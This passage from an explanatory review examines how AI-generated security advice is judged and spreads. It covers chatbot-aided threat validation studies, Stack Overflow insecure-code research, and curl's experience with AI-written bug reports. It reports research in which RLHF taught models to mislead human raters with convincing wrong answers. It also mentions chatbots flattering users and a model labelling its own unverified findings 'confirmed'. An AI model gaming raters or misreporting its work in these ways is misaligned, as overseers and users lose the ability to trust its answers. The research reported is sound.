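| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Chatbot and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with only the chatbot accepted two more real threats than students with no aids, but also 1.6 more false ones. The advice made them more likely to accept threats in general, but hardly any better at telling real ones from false ones. If the study had measured only recall, the chatbot would have appeared clearly helpful. The group with both aids did barely better than guessing, although it had the most material to check the advice against.

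All 21 students with the chatbot took its first answer. Most were beginners, which Mbaka and Tuma offer as a possible reason for the false alarms. Of the 21, 10 agreed that the chatbot was useful in the GitHub scenario and 14 in the Kubernetes one. With about ten students per group, a few unusual people could have produced much of the pattern.

Parts of the answer key are disputable. In one bogus threat, an attacker with no account or privileges submits code to the repository. The stated reason this can't happen is that owners can switch on rules to protect their branches (separate lines of work in a repository). But the only assumption listed for the threat was that the attacker can reach the repository. A student could reasonably have wondered whether the owner had switched the rules on, and answering "yes" because of that doubt would have counted as an error.

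The plan was to repeat the experiment with practitioners. *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), a set of workshop slides, summarises a later experiment with four groups. People with some extra material did no better than people with none, and adding more didn't help either. Diagrams and chatbots were equivalent. The slides give no numbers and don't specify who took part, but they list the use of students as a limitation of most of Mbaka's research. Numerical results from practitioners don't seem to have been published.

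A separate experiment, which involved no AI, supports the part about diagrams. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students in two countries to sort real threats from fabricated ones. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, found data flow diagrams more useful, but the data flow diagrams had no significant effect on their verdicts. Verreydt and colleagues leave for future work the question of what makes users perceive a model's threats as useful. That work would be more valuable if it also checked whether the threats are real.

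### Preferred answers and trained persuasion

Two studies from 2024 look at why readers accept wrong answers. Neither focuses on security, and both used models that are long out of date.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% of them verbose. In a small user study, 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because they were thorough and well written, and overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Someone with a single answer and a deadline would probably catch fewer errors than these programmers, who had been asked to compare answers.

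In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can make errors harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to give more of the answers that people rate highly. If raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, the training rewards both. The researchers gave people roughly three to ten minutes to judge each answer, using answers from before and after the training. The training didn't make the models more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

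This is like the second model in the opening example, except that here the share of wrong answers didn't fall. The time limit probably matters a lot, since a reviewer with an afternoon and a way to run the code would catch more. Developers can also train a model on whether its code passes automatic tests, so that the training signal doesn't depend on a rater's impression. That helps less with security than with most programming, because a program that reuses a nonce still passes ordinary tests, and there is usually no test to run on written advice.

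## What happens when AI-written security advice is posted on forums

A wrong answer in a private chat misleads one person, but if that person posts it on a public forum, thousands of people may read it and some will copy the code into their own programs. Companies that train language models may also collect the page as training data for their next model. Researchers measured the early steps of this process before chatbots existed, so their results show how well forums handled bad advice from people.

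### Votes and accepted answers

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users vote answers up or down, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, and authors earn reputation points from the votes. If this system worked for security, insecure answers would get fewer upvotes and be accepted less often than secure ones.

To test this, Fischer, Wang and colleagues collected Java answers whose code used a security library (*How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, 2019). They kept only code that appeared in nearly the same form at least twice, and checked it by hand against a list of known mistakes, such as fixed keys, ECB mode and accepting any server's certificate. Of 1,429 answers posted between 2008 and 2017, 644 (45%) contained insecure code. Among answers about secure connections, 70% did.

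| Signal to the reader | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from votes | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share marked as accepted | 38% | 37% |

The difference in scores isn't statistically significant (p = 0.97), although it looks alarming. The test compares how the answers rank, and a few very popular insecure answers could have raised the average without changing the ranking much. So votes probably didn't favour insecure code, but both votes and acceptance were almost no help in identifying secure answers.

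Reputation was a slightly better guide than the paper suggests. It stresses that 34% of the answers by "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 points, were insecure (71 of 208). But the same figures put everybody else at 47%. (Another passage in the paper gives 26 of 72 for trusted users, which is also about a third.)

An insecure answer can easily win votes because it makes an error message go away. The largest group of insecure code had 32 near-copies, all posted to help people set up secure connections or fix connection errors. Askers accepted 13 of these answers. Only one answer warned against using the code in a real product, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning. In another thread, somebody asked for AES encryption in ECB mode, and a user with 27,700 points supplied it without mentioning that ECB is insecure. The user did what the asker requested,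 much like the chatbots that praised the encrypted vault in HelpBench.

The 45% isn't an estimate for all security answers on the site, since code that people repeat may differ from code that appears once. Some old answers also recommended methods that experts rejected only later, such as an early version of the encryption protocol TLS. But those answers stayed online, and the researchers found few newer ones that corrected them.

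### From a forum page into an app

An insecure answer does no damage until somebody uses it. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for forum code in finished Android apps:

1. They extracted 3,834 distinct pieces of security code from Android threads on Stack Overflow.
2. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 pieces that came from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements.
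3. They trained a program on these labels and used it to classify the full set. In its best test round, it caught 65 of 84 insecure pieces and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones.
4. They compared the structure of each piece with the code of 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play.

The program classified 1,161 pieces of code as insecure. Security code from Stack Overflow appeared in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those (196,403 apps) contained at least one insecure piece.

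However, one piece of code, found in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of this. It replaces the check on a server's certificate with an empty function, so anybody who can intercept the connection can pose as the server. All the other insecure pieces together appeared in 43,941 apps (3.4%). The study is therefore strong evidence that one insecure piece of code spread widely, but much weaker evidence about forum advice in general.

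Most of the matches were with code from questions rather than advice. Code from questions appeared in 198,347 apps and code from answers in 40,786. Some developers may have copied code from people who were asking for help. The askers and the app developers may also have both taken the code from somewhere else, and the researchers acknowledge that a match can't rule this out. They consider copying from Stack Overflow very likely, partly because insecure code found in more apps also had more views on the site. The quarter of insecure answers whose code appeared in the most apps averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the quarter whose code appeared in the fewest.

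Warnings didn't prevent insecure code from spreading. Commenters had warned about the certificate shortcut, and insecure code with a warning generally appeared in more apps than insecure code without one. The warnings are unlikely to have caused the copying, since popular code probably attracts both more critics and more users.

A laboratory study by Acar and colleagues, cited in the 2017 paper, compared developers who used different sources of information. Those who used Stack Overflow wrote the code that worked best but was the least secure. Those who used Android's official documentation wrote more secure code, but less of it worked.

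The last step is harm to users. Fischer, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on well-known apps containing such code exposed passwords and credit card numbers. These attacks show that the code is dangerous, but not that the apps' developers got it from a forum. All of this evidence concerns advice written by people. Researchers could use the same method to trace a chatbot's answer from a forum into an app, but they would first have to know which answers a chatbot wrote.

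### Recognising a generated answer

Stack Overflow banned generated answers in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. Such a rule is hard to enforce if posters don't admit to using a model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, added a question about AI use to their form for security reports. According to LWN's account of a talk by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting they had used AI. He also tried banning people, but they could open a new account the next day.

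Automatic detectors don't need the poster's honesty, but they make errors of their own. Let s be the true share of AI-written posts, d the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = s × d + (1 − s) × f

and therefore

s = (flagged share − f) ÷ (d − f)

An estimate of how much of a forum is AI-written means little without knowing how often the detector misses AI-written posts and how often it wrongly flags human ones, measured on posts like those in question. Suppose a detector flags 15% of a forum's posts and catches 80% of the AI-written ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of human posts, the true share of AI-written posts is about 13%. If it wrongly flags 10%, the true share is about 7%, and if it wrongly flags 15%, there may be no AI-written posts at all. A security answer full of standard phrases may look generated when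 it isn't. Many posts are also mixtures, for example when somebody edits a chatbot's draft or has it correct their English.

Undetected AI answers could also mislead readers by repetition. When several people recommend the same thing, readers may take this as independent confirmation, even if all the answers came from the same chatbot. Relying on repetition was already unsafe on Stack Overflow, where each piece of insecure code had 3.8 near-copies on average, compared with 3.0 for each piece of secure code.

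### Reports that sounded like experts' work

The curl project has unusually good records of what happens when strangers send in AI-written security text. These strangers are reporting supposed vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) rather than giving forum advice, and experienced maintainers check each report. If these maintainers spend hours on convincing nonsense, a beginner on a forum has little chance of spotting it.

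From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty on the platform HackerOne. In about five and a half years, it received 477 reports. The maintainers confirmed 73 (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs, while 311 (65%) were neither, so most reports were already invalid before AI-written ones became common.

*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of submissions confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless generated reports. Slop alone can't explain the fall. If 5 of every 100 reports are real and 20 are slop, removing the slop raises the confirmed share only to 5 in 80, or about 6%. Stenberg thinks AI had misled many of the other reporters too, but that this was harder to see. He also suggests that people had already found the easy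 flaws.

The rate of real findings hardly changed. The bounty's total of real findings rose from 73 in about October 2024 to 87 in January 2026, which is still roughly one a month. The confirmed share of reports fell mainly because bad reports increased.

The titles on Stenberg's public list of slop reports use correct terminology. One title, "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm (CWE-327) in libcurl", includes the right number from the catalogue of weaknesses. Others name buffer overflows and double frees, which are real types of memory error in C programs. A scoring method that only matched labels would have given these reports credit.

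By 2024, Stenberg had noticed that obviously bad reports take only minutes to reject, while long ones that look good waste more time. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. Eight such reports arrived in one week in July 2025. Even at half an hour per person, they would take 12 to 16 hours of work, and some members have only about three hours a week for curl.

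In May 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Stenberg announced instant bans for slop and said that curl had not received one valid report made with AI help. When bans and public ridicule proved too weak, the project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted people who hoped for a quick reward. That is plausible, but HackerOne's figures show no real increase in reports over the same year at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Something besides money must have drawn people to curl, perhaps its fame.

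### The same readers, better tools

The slop then almost disappeared. In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, and by April it was again confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports arrived about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. The end of the bounty may have helped, but better models probably mattered more. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend.

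In August 2025, curl received its first accurate report that seemed to rely on AI, from Google's Big Sleep team, three months after Stenberg said there had been none. By May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. The table shows how many of the vulnerabilities claimed at different times were real.

| Source of the claims | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs instead |
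|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, April 2019 to about October 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) | 92 (19%) |
| Reports in 2025 | about two a week in the first half | below 5% | no figure |
| Reports in spring 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | a larger share than before |
| Scan with Anthropic's model Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) |

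The Mythos report described its five findings as "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but that label came from the model that made the claims, so it added no evidence. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the security team spent hours on the findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug.

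The November scan's precision depends on what counts as a correct claim. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five real vulnerabilities among 45 findings, a precision of 11%. If any real bug counts, 41 findings were correct, or 91%. The project had also raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities by then, so some rejected findings might have passed a year earlier. Stenberg thinks the reports were good but called bugs vulnerabilities far too often. He adds that people who report flaws also make this mistake.

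One of the 45 findings was a false report that a correct piece of code was unsafe, and the recommended change would have created the reported vulnerability. The curl maintainers rejected the change because they knew the code, but a forum reader could easily have applied it without realizing it was harmful.

The same scanner also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using it reported that a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and released a fix on 14 October. In November, Stenberg wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed in 2026. In April he had expected close to 50 for the whole year.

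Handling good reports has also exhausted the maintainers, who accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give themselves time to recover. Since 26 October they have asked people to submit minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit those flaws before a fix is out, a drawback Stenberg accepts.

Stenberg still complains in *ignore the slop* that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. But he praises them for often including a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. A maintainer can run it to see whether the claim is true, however well the report is written. Written advice rarely comes with a test like this.

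### Private chats and typical forum answers

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of a forum. Citing 2024 papers by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* points out that a chat is private and that nobody else reviews the answer. On a forum, other users can debate and improve an answer.

The Stack Overflow figures suggest that this review was often weak, and it could be slow even when it worked. In 2011, an asker accepted an answer that recommended DES, an obsolete cipher. Several people criticised it in comments, but nobody posted a secure answer until 2013. Everybody who visited the page after that could see the correction. A mistake in a private chat gets no such correction, and the next person may receive the same mistake. Mistakes in private chats are also harder to study, because researchers can't search those chats for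 insecure code as they searched Stack Overflow.

It isn't clear how many of these chats replace forum posts. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* sorted 450 real prompts by purpose, and the largest group, at a third of the prompts, asked for general knowledge. Many of those resembled searches, such as asking what a covert channel is, so without a chatbot some people would probably have used a search engine rather than a forum. The sample contained equal numbers of prompts from nine topics, so the proportions don't describe security chats as a whole.

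Moving from forums to chatbots could even improve the advice people get. If a share a of answers comes from a model with an insecurity rate m, and the rest come from people with a rate h, the overall rate is

a × m + (1 − a) × h

If h is the 45% from Stack Overflow and a model wrote half of all answers, GPT-4's misuse rate of about 70% in the Java tests would raise the overall rate to about 58%. GPT-5.5's rate of 36.6% would instead lower it to about 41%, and its rate of 17.7% when told to write secure code would lower it to about 31%.

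These comparisons are rough because the tasks and the lists of mistakes differ. The forum answers also date from 2008 to 2017, and forum users may have improved since. A fair test would give people and models the same questions and have the same graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The comparison by Kabir and colleagues covered general programming and an obsolete model, and HelpBench scored only models' answers. Still, for ordinary questions about Java security, a current model's answer is probably at least as safe as a typical old forum answer. A forum that bans all AI-written answers may therefore lose some good ones.

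### Back into training data

Public code and discussions are useful for training language models, so advice posted on a forum may influence what a model says later. Stenberg believes models were able to rewrite curl in another programming language quickly because they had trained on its code for years. Meiklejohn and colleagues reworded the Reddit posts for HelpBench partly to keep models from memorising them.

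Some mistakes in model-written code closely resemble old forum mistakes. In the 2017 study, Stack Overflow code contained the fixed key "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey". In the tests by Mousavi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote the key "ThisIsASecretKey". Both the forum code and GPT-4's programs often used ECB mode, and Copilot produced code that accepted any certificate. These similarities are consistent with the models having learned from forums but don't prove it, because ECB is Java's default and anybody inventing an example key might write something similar.

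If forums now contain many AI-written answers, a model trained on them could learn to repeat another model's mistakes. None of the studies here measured how often this happens or how much it changes a model's advice. The effect would depend on how developers select their training data. Choosing highly scored or accepted answers probably removes ones that don't work, but it would have done very little to remove insecure answers from the 2019 data. Of the 536 accepted answers in that study, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all the answers.
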